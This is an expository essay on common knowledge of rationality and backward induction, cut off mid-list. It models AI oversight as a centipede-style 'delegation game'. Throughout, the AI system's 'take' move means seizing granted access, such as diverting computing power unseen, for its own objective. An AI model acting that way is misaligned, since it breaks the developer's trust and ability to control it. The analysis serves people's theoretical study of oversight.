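# Common knowledge of rationality in game-theoretic models of AI development and oversight

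## Sequential games, optimisers and common knowledge

Common knowledge of rationality is the assumption that each player in a game chooses what is best by its own standards, that each knows the others do so, that each knows the others know it, and so on without end. Game theory has long relied on this assumption, and many models of AI development include it, with companies, governments and AI systems as the players. When everyone moves once and simultaneously, the assumption is a strong idealisation but a coherent one. It is harder to maintain when players take turns, because each player watches the others and may see a move that no player who fits the assumption would have made. Can a developer and an AI system each be an optimiser, and each know the other to be one, at every step?

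The formalism is not restricted to human players. Bonanno (2015), in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, notes that the players are unthinking organisms in evolutionary biology, artificial agents in computer science and ordinary people in behavioural work. Whether a particular AI system behaves like the idealised player of the traditional theory is a separate, empirical question.

### The delegation game

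Suppose a developer has trained an AI system and has to decide how much access to give it. At the first move, the developer either stops, which keeps the system on closely supervised tasks, or lets it work on the company's own code. The system then either takes, meaning that it uses the access for its own objective (by diverting computing power, for example), or does the work and hands the result back. If it hands the result back, the developer can either stop, withdrawing the access and keeping the finished work, or give the system free use of the company's servers and budget. At the fourth and last move, the system either takes, now with access to much more, or finishes the project and hands control back.

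| Decision point | Who chooses | Choice that ends the game | Payoffs (developer, AI system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Stop | (1, 0) |
| 2 | AI system | Take | (0, 2) |
| 3 | Developer | Stop | (3, 1) |
| 4 | AI system | Take | (2, 4) |
| 4 | AI system | Hand control back | (5, 3) |

The sum of the two payoffs grows from 1 to 8 as the game goes on. But a player who lets the game continue always ends up one point worse off if the other player ends it at the next move.

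This is a short version of the centipede game, which goes back to *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) and is named for the hundred moves of its traditional version. The payoffs are from a six-move version, cut off here after the fourth move, which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) takes from a standard textbook. *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* (Ben-Porath, 1992) uses a four-move game of the same shape. Its payoffs match these at the last three outcomes, but at the second outcome its first player gets −1 where the developer here gets 0. The same reasoning applies to both games.

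A game tree shows every way a sequential game could go. It branches at decision points, where one player must choose, and each path through it ends in an outcome with a payoff for every player. The game has perfect information if whoever is about to move knows all the moves made so far. This assumption favours the developer, since a real system might well divert computing power without being seen.

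A strategy is a complete plan that names a choice for each of a player's decision points, including those that play never reaches. The developer has two decision points with two choices at each, so it has four strategies, as does the AI system. One of the developer's strategies is "stop at 1, and go on at 3", which sounds odd because a developer who stops at 1 will never reach 3. Bonanno asks what it could mean to "choose" the second half of such a plan. Since the player never acts on that half, it might describe what the player would do if, contrary to its own decision, the game got that far, or it might describe what the other player expects it to do there. He would rather model the two separately than use one word for both.

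Apt and Simon define a reduced strategy, which leaves out every decision point that the player's own earlier choices rule out. The developer has three reduced strategies, compared with four full ones. The usual solution of the game still needs the full plan, though, because what the AI system should do at 2 depends on what the developer would do at 3, even if play never reaches 3. Decision points that are not reached when everyone follows the predicted play are called off-path, and most of the problems with common knowledge of rationality arise there.

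### Rational players

A player who doesn't know what the others will do can still assign a probability to each possibility. The expected utility of a choice is then the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of consistency conditions ranks those gambles by expected utility on some scale. A rational player, or optimiser, is one that chooses whatever maximises its expected utility given its beliefs.

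Suppose that the AI system, at decision point 2, thinks the developer is as likely to stop at 3 as to go on. (The example is Ben-Porath's, and his payoffs are the same at this stage.) Taking now is worth 2. Handing the work back is worth 1 if the developer stops and 4 if the developer goes on, because the AI system can then take at the last move. The expected payoff from handing back is 2.5, so a rational AI system hands the work back. Handing back is better whenever the AI system puts the chance that the developer will go on above one third. The threshold is also one third for the developer at 1 and 3, where it applies to the chance that the AI system will not take at its next move.

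So rationality alone determines only the last move, where nothing is left to guess. At every earlier move, the rational choice depends on what the player expects the other to do. Rosenthal thought that games of this kind should in general be treated this way, rather than by the standard equilibrium approach. Players should assign their own probabilities to every later choice in the game and then decide as a lone decision-maker would. A developer that follows his advice continues at 1 if it thinks the AI system is likely enough to do the work. Common knowledge of rationality appears to take away players' freedom to assign their own probabilities, by fixing what those probabilities have to be.

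In these models, "rational" describes how a player chooses, regardless of whether its goals are good or even sane, so an AI system with a destructive objective can be perfectly rational and a well-meaning developer can fail to be. A player's payoffs are supposed to include everything it cares about, so any concern the AI system has for the developer is already part of its payoffs.

The standard analysis also assumes that the players know every player's payoffs. Bonanno calls it much more demanding to assume that a player knows its opponents' preferences than that it knows its own, and more demanding still when the payoffs carry information about attitudes to risk, as they must for expected utility to make sense. This is a strong assumption to make about an AI system, since even its developer may be unable to determine its objective. The difficulties discussed below arise even when the assumption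 is granted.

### Knowledge, certainty and common knowledge

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of possible states of the world and, for each player, a partition of those states into cells. Two states are in the same cell if the player cannot tell them apart. A player knows something at a given state if it is true in every state in the cell containing that state. Knowledge in this sense depends only on what a player's information rules out, so the model can be applied to an AI system without deciding whether the system has a mind.

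Here is an example with four states. E is the fact that the AI system is an optimiser. The system can tell whether it is one. The developer has to rely on a test that only an optimiser passes, and the result may get lost. If the result arrives, the developer sends the system a confirmation, which may also get lost.

| State | What has happened | States the developer cannot rule out | States the AI system cannot rule out |
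|---|---|---|---|
| A | The AI system is not an optimiser | A, B | A |
| B | It is an optimiser, but the test result gets lost | A, B | B, C |
| C | The result arrives, but the confirmation gets lost | C, D | B, C |
| D | The result and the confirmation both arrive | C, D | D |

E is true in B, C and D. The AI system knows E in all three states, and the developer knows it in C and D, so E is mutual knowledge in C and D. In D, each of them also knows that both know E. In C, the AI system does not know this, because it cannot rule out B, where the developer does not know E. In D, the developer cannot rule out C, so it does not know that the AI system knows that the developer knows E. E is therefore not common knowledge even in D.

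In symbols, let $K_iE$ be the set of states at which player $i$ knows E, and let $KE$ be the set of states at which every player knows it. Applying $K$ repeatedly gives

$$E=\{B,C,D\},\quad KE=\{C,D\},\quad KKE=\{D\},\quad KKKE=\varnothing.$$

E is common knowledge at a state that survives every round. No state does here, not even D, where everything has gone as well as it could. A quicker check is to start at a state, move to any state that one of the players cannot rule out there, and repeat from the new state. If these steps can lead to a state where E is false, E is not common knowledge at the starting state. From D, they lead to C, then B, then A, where E is false.

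A further confirmation from the AI system would add one more link to the chain, but the chain would still be finite. A public event, by contrast, does produce common knowledge. If the developer runs the test in front of the AI system, and each sees the other see the result, D has its own cell for both players. Then both know E, both know that both know it, and no later round can remove D.

In this model, knowledge is always true because the actual state lies in the player's own cell, but beliefs can be false. Ben-Porath calls a player certain of an event if the player gives it probability 1. He defines common certainty to mean that the event has occurred, each player is certain of it, each is certain that the others are certain of it, and so on. Without the requirement that the event has occurred, common certainty could be false, because two parties can be certain of a falsehood and certain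 of each other's certainty at every level.

The difference between common knowledge and common belief often matters little in games with simultaneous moves. Bonanno shows that, for a standard notion of rationality, both allow exactly the same choices in these games. The difference matters a good deal in sequential games, because a player who is certain of something may later see the opposite happen and have to decide what to believe next, whereas a player who knows something never has to revise it.

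### Solving the game from the end

Backward induction is the usual way to solve a game like this one. Apt and Simon write it as an algorithm that picks a decision point from which every choice leads directly to an outcome, selects the best choice for the player there, and assigns the resulting payoffs to that point, which is then treated as an outcome. The algorithm repeats these steps until only the first point of the tree remains.

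At decision point 4, the AI system gets 4 by stopping and 3 by going on, so it stops, and the payoffs from that point are (2, 4). At point 3, the developer therefore gets 3 by stopping and 2 by going on, so it stops, and the payoffs are (3, 1). At point 2, the AI system gets 2 by stopping and 1 by going on, so it stops there too. The developer therefore stops at the first move, where it gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going on.

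(The same procedure shows that cutting off the textbook version was harmless. In the six-move game, backward induction puts the value (5, 3) on the fifth decision point, which is exactly the outcome that stands there in the delegation game.)

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The delegation game has four of them if the players do not randomise, and the developer stops at the first move in all four. In two of them, the AI system plans to take at move 2 but to hand control back at move 4. The plan for move 4 does not affect its payoff, because the game ends at move 1. If the game did reach move 4, handing control back would give the AI system a payoff of 3 instead of the 4 it could get by taking.

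Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept to exclude plans of this sort. A subgame is the rest of the game from some decision point on, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a combination of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the off-path ones. Apt and Simon prove that in any finite game with perfect information, backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. They also show that there is only one if no player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes. The delegation game meets that condition. In its only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the developer would stop at both of its decision points and the AI system would take at both of its own.

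This result depends on the AI system's goals as well as its rationality. Suppose both players were just as rational, but training had given the AI system a payoff of 5 for handing control back, instead of the 3 in the table. It would then hand control back at move 4, and the developer, expecting this, would continue at move 3. By the same reasoning, both would continue at the first two moves, and the outcome would be (5, 5).

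With the original payoffs, each step of the argument needs more knowledge than the one before it. The AI system takes at 4 because it is rational. The developer stops at 3 because it is rational and knows that the AI system is. For the AI system to take at 2, it has to know that the developer is rational and that the developer knows the AI system is rational. For the developer to stop at 1, it has to know that the AI system knows all this. In state D, the developer would lack this last premise even with the test result, the confirmation delivered and nobody doubting that the developer is an optimiser. A longer game would need more levels of knowledge, and common knowledge supplies enough for a game of any length. Robert Aumann later proved that, under one precise definition, common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome.

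In that outcome, the developer stops at once and gets 1, and the AI system gets 0. Three of the other four outcomes are better for both, and both know it. Apt and Simon remark that some people doubt the solution concept because its solution to the centipede game is counterintuitive. Human subjects in experiments seldom stop at the first move.

An unattractive result need not be inconsistent, and rational players do end up with poor outcomes in other games. The argument for this result has a stranger feature, which is that the developer's first move depends on what the AI system would do at 2. The AI system reaches 2 only if the developer has just gone on, and by the same argument a rational developer with this knowledge does not go on. Yet the AI system is still assumed to reason at 2 that the developer is rational and will stop at 3. Ben-Porath asks why the first player went on if it thinks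 according to the logic of backward induction.

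## Aumann's theorem and rationality at unreached decision points

The answer to Ben-Porath's question depends on what the backward-induction argument assumes about the AI system at decision point 2. Robert Aumann formalized the argument in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). Most of the later dispute is about his premise that players would choose rationally even at decision points they know play will not reach.

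### The theorem and its proof

Aumann's theorem covers finite games with perfect information in which no player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes. If the players' rationality is common knowledge when such a game starts, every player's strategy is the one that backward induction picks. (Apt and Simon show that a weaker condition on ties is enough: the player who moves at a decision point must not get equal payoffs from two outcomes that can still follow it.) Write $R$ for the event that all players are rational, $CKR$ for the event that $R$ is common knowledge, and $I$ for the event that all strategies are the backward-induction ones. Then the theorem is

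$$CKR\subseteq I.$$

The framework is the one used above for the test and its confirmations, except that each state now also specifies a complete strategy for every player. The premises are these:

- The game itself, including everyone's payoffs, is common knowledge.
- What a player knows is true.
- Each player knows its own strategy.
- Each player is rational at all of its decision points, including those it knows play will not reach. Aumann calls this substantive rationality.
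- The players have common knowledge of all this at the start of play. The theorem assumes nothing about what they would know later.

"Rational" is a fairly low standard here, which a player fails only if, at one of its decision points, it knows of another strategy that would give it a higher payoff from there on. Suppose the AI system at 2 thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer will go on at 3. Handing the work back then has an expected payoff of 1.3 and taking has a payoff of 2, so an optimiser takes. Handing the work back would also meet Aumann's standard, because the system doesn't *know* that the developer will stop. An optimiser never chooses what it knows to be worse, so it always meets the standard, and the theorem applies to optimisers too.

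In the delegation game, the proof follows the steps of backward induction, using what the player knows at each one. It applies to any state at which rationality is common knowledge. At decision point 4, the AI system knows its own plan and would know if that plan were the worse one, so a rational system plans to take. At decision point 3, the developer knows that the AI system is rational and would therefore take, so the developer plans to stop.

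At 2, the argument requires the AI system to know that the developer plans to stop at 3. The previous step showed that the developer has this plan in every state where rationality is common knowledge. When rationality is common knowledge, each player knows that it is, so the AI system knows the developer's plan and plans to take. At 1, the developer knows the AI system's plan by the same reasoning, and stops.

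The general step has the same form. If $v$ is a decision point of player $i$, and $I_{>v}$ is the event that all choices after $v$ are the backward-induction ones, then

$$CKR=K_i\,CKR\subseteq K_i I_{>v}.$$

A rational player that knows what will happen after $v$ has only one choice left at $v$, since there are no ties.

This proof uses only what the players know at the start, before they observe any moves. At the second move, it relies on the AI system's initial knowledge, which includes that the developer will stop at 1 and that the system will never have to choose at 2. This is also why common knowledge of rationality is consistent in Aumann's framework. Apt and Simon give a model with a single state in which everyone has the backward-induction strategy, so rationality is trivially common knowledge. Whether it could remain common knowledge at every decision point as play goes on is a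 separate question, on which Philip Reny has an impossibility result.

### Requiring rationality only where play arrives

One response to worries about unreached decision points is to require only material rationality, meaning that a player chooses rationally at the decision points it actually faces. Aumann (1998) proved in *On the Centipede Game* that common knowledge of material rationality is enough for the first player to stop immediately in the centipede game. The proof applies to any game in which the players rank the outcomes in the same order as in his version, including the delegation game.

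This proof starts from the last decision point that play reaches in any state where material rationality is common knowledge, rather than from the end of the tree. If that point were 4, the AI system would take there, because it is rational wherever it gets to move, and the developer would have known this at 3. By going on at 3, the developer would have knowingly accepted 2 instead of 3 at a decision point that play did reach, so it would not have been rational. If the last point were 3, the AI system would have known at 2 that the game would end at the next move, and would have handed the work back for 1 when it could have taken 2. If it were 2, the developer would have gone on at 1 knowing that it would get 0 instead of 1. The last point must therefore be 1. As Aumann puts it, if some decision point is the last that play can possibly reach, the one before it should already have been the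 last.

The result depends on when one assesses the players' knowledge. In the 1995 paper, a choice's rationality depends on what the player knows at the start. The 1998 paper uses what the player knows on arriving at the decision point, and Aumann gives a three-state example to show that the difference matters. In a version of that example for the delegation game cut off after its third move, the developer will go on at 1 and stop at 3, and the AI system plans to hand the work back at 2. At the start, the AI system cannot tell this developer from one that would stop at 1 but would go on at 3 if play got there. Handing back would benefit the AI system against that other developer, so it doesn't know at the start that its plan is a bad one. Once the developer has gone on at 1, the AI system can rule that possibility out, and handing back becomes a mistake. By the 1995 standard, everyone in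 this example is materially rational, and this is common knowledge, yet play continues to the third move.

In other games, common knowledge of material rationality is too weak even with the later assessment. Suppose the developer and the AI system want exactly the same thing and play a three-move game where the developer moves first and third. If the developer stops at move 1, each gets 2. If the AI system stops at move 2, each gets 1, and if the developer stops at move 3, each gets 0. If nobody stops, each gets 3. (The game comes from Pacuit and Roy's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2012), where the players are Ann and Bob.) Under backward induction, both players continue at every move.

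Now suppose it is common knowledge that the developer stops at 1, that the AI system would stop at 2, and that the developer would go on at 3. The developer's choice is rational, because going on would get it a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Play reaches no other decision point, so material rationality requires nothing more. The AI system's plan to stop at 2 is a mistake, since it knows the developer would go on at 3, but play never reaches 2. In the centipede game, any play that lasts beyond the first move includes a mistake at a decision point that play reaches. Here, the mistake that makes the outcome worse is at a point that play does not reach, and only an assumption about such points can rule it out.

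### How much knowledge the argument needs

The 1995 proof also uses less than common knowledge. It requires the developer at 3 to know something about the AI system at 4, without requiring the AI system at 4 to know anything about the developer. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, call the weaker condition forward knowledge of rationality. For two players who move once each, it requires player 1 to be rational and to know that player 2 is rational, or $R_1\cap K_1R_2$, and it places no restriction on what player 2 believes about player 1.

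For longer games the definition is recursive. At a last decision point, the condition is simply that the player there chooses rationally. At any earlier one, the player must choose rationally and know that the condition holds at each decision point that comes next. Let $R_n$ be the event that whoever moves at point $n$ chooses rationally there, and let $D$ and $A$ stand for the developer and the AI system. In the delegation game,

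$$Q_4=R_4,\quad Q_3=R_3\cap K_DQ_4,\quad Q_2=R_2\cap K_AQ_3,\quad Q_1=R_1\cap K_DQ_2,$$

and $Q_1$ is forward knowledge of rationality for the whole game. In state D of the earlier example, $Q_2$ holds but the developer doesn't know that it does, so $Q_1$ fails.

Balkenborg and Winter use a two-state example to show that forward knowledge of rationality is weaker than common knowledge of rationality. Player 2 chooses rationally in both states but cannot tell them apart. In one state, player 1 makes a choice that is worse for it whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore never knows that player 1 is rational, so rationality is not common knowledge in either state. In the other state, player 1 chooses rationally, forward knowledge still holds, and both players play as backward induction predicts.

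Balkenborg and Winter's main theorem concerns conditions stated purely in terms of who is rational and who knows what. Any such condition that guarantees backward induction in every game with a given order of moves implies forward knowledge of rationality. These conditions do not depend on the payoffs, so the proof changes the payoffs while keeping the players' knowledge and rationality fixed. In the two-player case, player 1 can choose a terrible option, choose a safe option or pass the move to player 2. Player 1 picks the terrible option where it is irrational, picks the safe one where it is rational and knows that player 2 is, and passes where it is rational but lacks this knowledge. With suitable payoffs, these choices fit the definition of rationality, and the players follow backward induction exactly where forward knowledge holds. A condition that guarantees backward induction in this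 game as well can therefore hold only where forward knowledge does.

A particular game may require less than the condition that covers every game with a given order of moves. For example, if player 1 has a move that is best whatever player 2 does, it is enough that both are rational, and neither has to know anything about the other.

If a developer continues at 1, the theorem implies that either it isn't rational or it doesn't know that $Q_2$ holds. In the second case, the developer may be unsure whether the AI system is rational or unsure what the AI system knows. Balkenborg and Winter also show that common knowledge of the payoffs is unnecessary if forward knowledge covers payoffs as well as rationality.

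Dov Samet's *Common Belief of Rationality in Games of Perfect Information* (2013) replaces knowledge of rationality with belief, which may be wrong. Aumann's theorem still holds for substantive rationality. If rationality is defined by what players believe instead of what they know, common belief in it implies backward induction. The 1995 proof uses what each player is convinced of about later moves, and a player that is convinced acts the same way as one that knows.

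Aumann's 1998 result can fail in the delegation game when knowledge is replaced by belief. Suppose the AI system is certain that the developer will stop at 1, because it thinks the developer expects it to take at 2. It is also certain that the developer would go on at 3 if play got there, so it plans to hand the work back at 2. The developer knows all this, so it goes on at 1, receives the finished work, and stops at 3 with a payoff of 3. At every decision point that play reaches, the player there does what is best given its beliefs. Each player is certain that the other does so, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, but the AI system is mistaken about what the developer will do. Samet found that if the players' beliefs are consistent with one another, in a sense he defines, common belief in material rationality in the centipede game does lead to common belief in backward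 induction. So replacing knowledge by belief makes little difference if rationality extends to unreached decision points, but a great deal if it doesn't. Ben-Porath's theorem, which allows several outcomes in centipede games, also uses certainty that can turn out to be false.

### What an unexpected move shows

Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward-induction strategies after someone had deviated from them. In *Rationality and Backward Induction* he described this claim as generally accepted and turned to Aumann's theorem as a formal defence of the opposite conclusion. He objects that a player who deviates has given evidence of irrationality. If the developer goes on at 1, the AI system has seen it make a move that a rational developer with common knowledge of rationality would not make, so it is unclear why the system should still expect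 the developer to stop at 3.

According to Pacuit and Roy, the second player in a similar game can think either that the first player doubts that the second is rational and expects it to play accordingly, or that the first player has made a mistake. Either way, rationality is no longer common knowledge.

Aumann replied to Binmore in 1996 and maintained in the 1998 paper that the objection is unsound. His 1995 definitions protect the theorem from it. Common knowledge refers to the start of play, and in every state that meets the assumption the developer stops at 1. If the developer goes on, the theorem doesn't apply to the actual state, so the AI system's surprise doesn't refute it. The 1998 proof avoids the issue for centipede games because it doesn't involve what anyone would do at an unreached decision point.

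This defends the theorem as mathematics, but it leaves open whether the definition of substantive rationality is the right one. The definition assesses the AI system's plan for decision point 2 by what the system knows at the start, when it is sure that 2 will not come up. Binmore asks what the system would do at 2 after seeing the developer's move, when it would have different information. In their survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul count Binmore, Samet and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker among those who concluded that the standard models are incomplete. The models lack an account of what players would believe at the decision points they don't expect to reach.

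### Stalnaker's model and Halpern's diagnosis

At a round table in 1998, Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated that it does not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000) showed that both were right. Aumann and Stalnaker agreed that a player is substantively rational if, for each of its decision points, it would be rational there if it were to get there. According to Halpern, the two apparently had the same definitions but understood "if it were to get there" differently.

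To make the difference exact, Halpern used a variant of Stalnaker's model that is as close as possible to Aumann's. It adds a function that selects, for any state and any decision point, the closest state in which play reaches that point. The function must meet three conditions. Play must reach the decision point in the selected state. If play already reaches it in the original state, the function must select the original state. The players' plans from that decision point on must be the same in both states. A player is rational in Stalnaker's sense if, at each of its decision points, its choice is rational given what it knows in the selected state rather than the original one.

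The three-move game with identical payoffs shows what this changes. Pacuit and Roy model it with five states. The developer always knows the actual state, but the AI system cannot tell w2 from w3.

| State | Developer at 1 | AI system at 2 | Developer at 3 | States the AI system cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Stop | Stop | Go on | w1 |
| w2 | Go on | Stop | Go on | w2, w3 |
| w3 | Go on | Stop | Stop | w2, w3 |
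| w4 | Go on | Go on | Go on | w4 |
| w5 | Go on | Go on | Stop | w5 |

Suppose the actual state is w1, the situation described above, in which the developer stops at once and each player gets a payoff of 2. By Aumann's standard, the AI system is not substantively rational in w1. It knows that the developer would go on at decision point 3, and so that going on at decision point 2 would give it a payoff of 3, while stopping there would give it only 1.

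By Stalnaker's standard, the AI system's plan for 2 is assessed in the closest state in which play reaches 2, which is w2. The plans for 2 and 3 are the same there as in w1. But in w2 the AI system cannot rule out w3, where the developer would stop at 3 and leave both with nothing. It doesn't know that going on is better, so stopping is rational. The developer's plan for 3, assessed in w4, is rational too, and so is its choice at 1. In w1 neither player considers any other state possible, so it is common knowledge that both are substantively rational in Stalnaker's sense. They also want the same thing, yet they end up with a payoff of 2 each when they could have had 3.

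There is a case for the AI system's doubt. In w1 it is common knowledge that the developer would go on at 3. But going on at 1 would be a mistake, since the developer knows that the AI system would stop at 2, and a developer that has made one mistake might make another. This is Binmore's objection in a precise model. The reasoning supports itself, because the AI system plans to stop on the grounds that going on at 1 would be a mistake, and it is a mistake only because of that plan.

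Halpern found the extra condition that excludes such cases. When the function selects a state for some decision point, a player may consider plans from that point on possible in the selected state only if the player also considers them possible in the original state. The example violates this condition because the AI system considers it possible in w2 that the developer would stop at 3, but rules this out in w1. Common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction if this fourth condition holds, as Aumann said, but need not if only the first three hold, as Stalnaker said.

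The two sides differ on whether a player's beliefs about the rest of the game may change when we suppose that play has reached a decision point it was not going to reach. Halpern notes that his condition prevents a player from gaining new doubts but not from losing old ones. Keeping beliefs fixed would also require the converse condition, which Aumann's theorem doesn't need. Halpern considers the first three conditions reasonable for games in general and leaves open what else to require of the selection function.

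In the delegation game, the developer stops at the first move on either reading, if we assess each player's choices by what it knows on reaching a decision point. When play reaches a decision point, the selected state is the actual one, so a player that is rational in Stalnaker's sense is also materially rational, and Aumann's 1998 theorem applies. The readings differ on what the AI system would do if the developer went on. It would take on Aumann's reading, but on Stalnaker's it might hand the work back, because it might no longer be sure that the developer would stop at 3.

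Boudewijn de Bruin's *Common Knowledge of Rationality in Extensive Games* (2008) criticises both defenders and opponents of the backward-induction claim. He argues that defences like Aumann's treat the game as a single event, in which everyone in effect chooses a whole plan at once, but use a principle of rationality that doesn't fit this view. Opponents, of whom he takes Reny as his example, treat the game as unfolding over many moments, and in his view they rely on implausible principles of belief revision.

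The disagreement is partly about what kind of situation a game tree describes. Two programs that the players write in advance and never change are close to de Bruin's single event. The delegation game, as described here, happens in sequence, with the AI system deciding what to do only after it sees that the developer has granted it access. A model of that decision needs an assumption about what the system believes after a move it had ruled out, and common knowledge of rationality at the start doesn't provide one.

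## Whether rationality can be common knowledge at every decision point

Aumann's theorem assumes common knowledge of rationality only at the start of the game. But if the AI system is to choose at decision point 2 as backward induction predicts, it seems natural to require that it still have this knowledge after seeing the developer continue.

The weaker requirement is that rationality stay common knowledge as long as play goes as predicted. This adds nothing in the delegation game, because the developer stops at 1 and the game ends before anyone learns anything. A much more demanding requirement is that rationality would be common knowledge at every decision point play could reach, including those reached by unpredicted moves. Reny (1989), in *Common Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, argued informally that this is impossible in a large class of sequential games.

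Reny's later papers replace common knowledge with common belief, which makes the claim stronger. Nobody can know that the developer is rational if it isn't, so common knowledge of its rationality fails at a point that only an irrational developer would reach. A false belief could survive there, but Reny shows that in most games common belief in rationality cannot hold at every decision point either.

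### The contradiction in the delegation game

Suppose that rationality is common belief at both 1 and 2. At 2, the AI system is certain that the developer is rational and that the developer expects it to take at 4. The system therefore expects the developer to stop at 3, so it takes at 2. At 1, the developer is certain that the system will reason this way, so it expects to get 0 by going on, and stops. The system can follow this argument too, but at 2 it has seen the developer go on. It cannot be certain both that the developer is rational and that the developer expected it to take. So rationality is not common belief at 2.

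The belief that breaks down need not be the belief that the developer is rational, as Pacuit and Roy's two explanations of such a move showed. Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, point out that the doubt may also lie at a higher level, for instance about whether the first player believes that the second believes it to be rational. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, gives a three-move example with players called Ann and Bob. Ann goes on at the first move because she is certain that Bob will go on at the second. She thinks he sees an even chance that she will blunder at the third move, which makes going on worth 4.5 to him, compared with 4 for stopping. Ann has no intention of blundering. Both players are rational and each is certain that the other is, but Ann thinks that Bob has doubts about her. Brandenburger describes her move as a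 bluff. (It fails, because Bob actually expects her to stop at the third move, so he stops at the second.)

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (1999), in *Hierarchies of Conditional Beliefs and Interactive Epistemology in Dynamic Games*, provide a mechanical test for contradictions of this kind. The test starts with a list of the decision points at which common certainty of rationality is supposed to hold, and then removes plans in rounds. In the first round, a plan survives if it is a best choice given some beliefs. In each later round, it must be a best choice for a player who is certain, at every listed point, that the other player's plan survived the round before. If a player runs out of plans, common certainty at all the listed points is impossible. With points 1 and 2 on the list, the delegation game goes like this:

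| Round | Developer's remaining plans | AI system's remaining plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop at 1; go on and stop at 3; go on twice | Take at 2; hand back and take at 4 |
| 2 | Stop at 1; go on and stop at 3 | Take at 2; hand back and take at 4 |
| 3 | Stop at 1; go on and stop at 3 | Take at 2 |
| 4 | Stop at 1 | Take at 2 |
| 5 | Stop at 1 | None |

In the fifth round, the AI system would have to be certain at decision point 2 that the developer's plan is to stop at decision point 1, even though it has just seen that the developer did not stop there.

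If only point 1 is on the list, nothing more is eliminated after the second round. The AI system can be certain at the start that the developer will stop, so it may believe anything if it reaches point 2. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that common certainty at the start is always possible in the games they study. But it does not guarantee backward induction, since the developer may continue and then stop at 3, and the AI system may hand the work back at 2. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, uses one example game to show that players who share a belief in rationality only at the beginning can rationally depart from subgame perfection, and that players cannot share that belief throughout every play of the game.

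### Reny's condition

*Common Belief and the Theory of Games with Perfect Information* (Reny 1993) gives an exact condition for when two players can have common belief in rationality throughout a game with perfect information and no ties. Reny worked with sets of strategies and did not model the players' beliefs explicitly. Battigalli and Siniscalchi restate his result in a model that includes those beliefs explicitly.

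"Throughout" covers slightly less than every decision point here. The condition concerns only relevant points, which have two properties:

- Rational players could reach the point, given some beliefs or other.
- The player who moves there has no choice that is best whatever the other player does.

Without the first property, reaching the point would prove that somebody was irrational, and the impossibility would be trivial. Without the second, the player's beliefs about the other player would make no difference to its choice. Decision point 4 of the delegation game is not relevant, because the AI system gets 4 by taking and 3 by handing control back, whatever it thinks of the developer.

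Let $P$ be the set of relevant points, and let $B$ be the set of points that play passes through under backward induction. Then

$$\text{common belief in rationality is possible at every point in }P\iff P\subseteq B.$$

When it is possible, the players follow the backward-induction path. The delegation game fails, since $P=\{1,2,3\}$ and $B=\{1\}$.

A game can meet the condition even if it has off-path points. Suppose the delegation game ended after the second move, with payoffs of (3, 1) if the AI system hands the work back. The system would take, so the developer would stop at point 1, and point 2 would be off-path. But taking is better for the system whatever it believes, including about why the developer went on, so point 2 is not relevant and the condition holds.

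Most games fail because backward induction follows only one path through a branching game tree. If two opening moves each lead to a point where the next player has a real decision to make, that path can pass through only one of those points. The other will usually still be relevant, since a point is relevant if any beliefs, however odd, would make the moves leading to it rational. A game passes only if all its relevant points lie along a single line and backward induction follows that line past the last of them. Battigalli and Siniscalchi call the class of such games very small.

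They also discuss a game of Reny's in which the first player goes left or right and real decisions follow either move. Common certainty of rationality is possible at the start and after a move left, or at the start and after a move right, but not at all three points together. If the players are certain that it would hold after either move, they can work out that the first player will go left, and a move right would then contradict what they were certain of. Checking each decision point separately therefore doesn't show whether common certainty of rationality can hold at all of them.

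Rationality can be common belief at every decision point in the following game. The first two moves are the same as in the delegation game, with payoffs of (1, 0) if the developer stops at 1 and (0, 2) if the AI system takes at 2. At 3, the developer ends the game by choosing between (3, 3) and (2, 4), and it chooses (3, 3) because it prefers 3 to 2. The AI system therefore hands the work back at 2, since this gives it 3 and taking would give it 2. The developer goes on at 1, since this gives it 3 and stopping would give it 1. The backward induction path therefore reaches every decision point, so players who follow the argument never see a move that surprises them.

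In the delegation game, going on at 3 leads to (2, 4), given that the AI system will take at 4. If we treat that last move as settled, this game differs from the delegation game only in the AI system's payoff when the developer keeps the finished work at 3. In the delegation game that payoff is 1, so the system has reason to take before the developer can stop. In this game it is 3, so the system has no such reason. The players are equally rational in both games, but whether they can go on believing this of each other depends on the payoffs.

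Common belief in rationality throughout the game would fully justify backward induction, but Reny's theorem implies that this justification is available only in games where the players reach every relevant decision point. The centipede game, where people most want a justification, isn't one of these games.

### Theories that undermine themselves

Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that anyone in a strategic situation can consult to find the rational decision. He asks whether such a book could recommend anything other than backward induction, and what logical limits it must respect. For the delegation game, the entry for decision point 1 would presumably be "stop". The entry for decision point 2 is then useful only to an AI system facing a developer who ignored the book or doubted that the system would follow it. If that entry assumes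 that everyone follows the book, the system reading it has just seen the assumption fail.

Basu (1990), in *On the non-existence of a rationality definition for extensive games*, reached a broader negative conclusion. Standard solutions such as subgame perfection require players to go on assuming that everyone is rational, even at a point that rational players could not have reached. Other theorists had tried to repair this, and Basu claimed to show that the problem is insoluble. His example is a variant of Rosenthal's game. Basu places four demands on any solution, meaning a rule that picks out the strategies a rational player may use, together with a way of classifying players as irrational:

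- The rule gives each player a set of permitted strategies, and any combination of permitted strategies is allowed.
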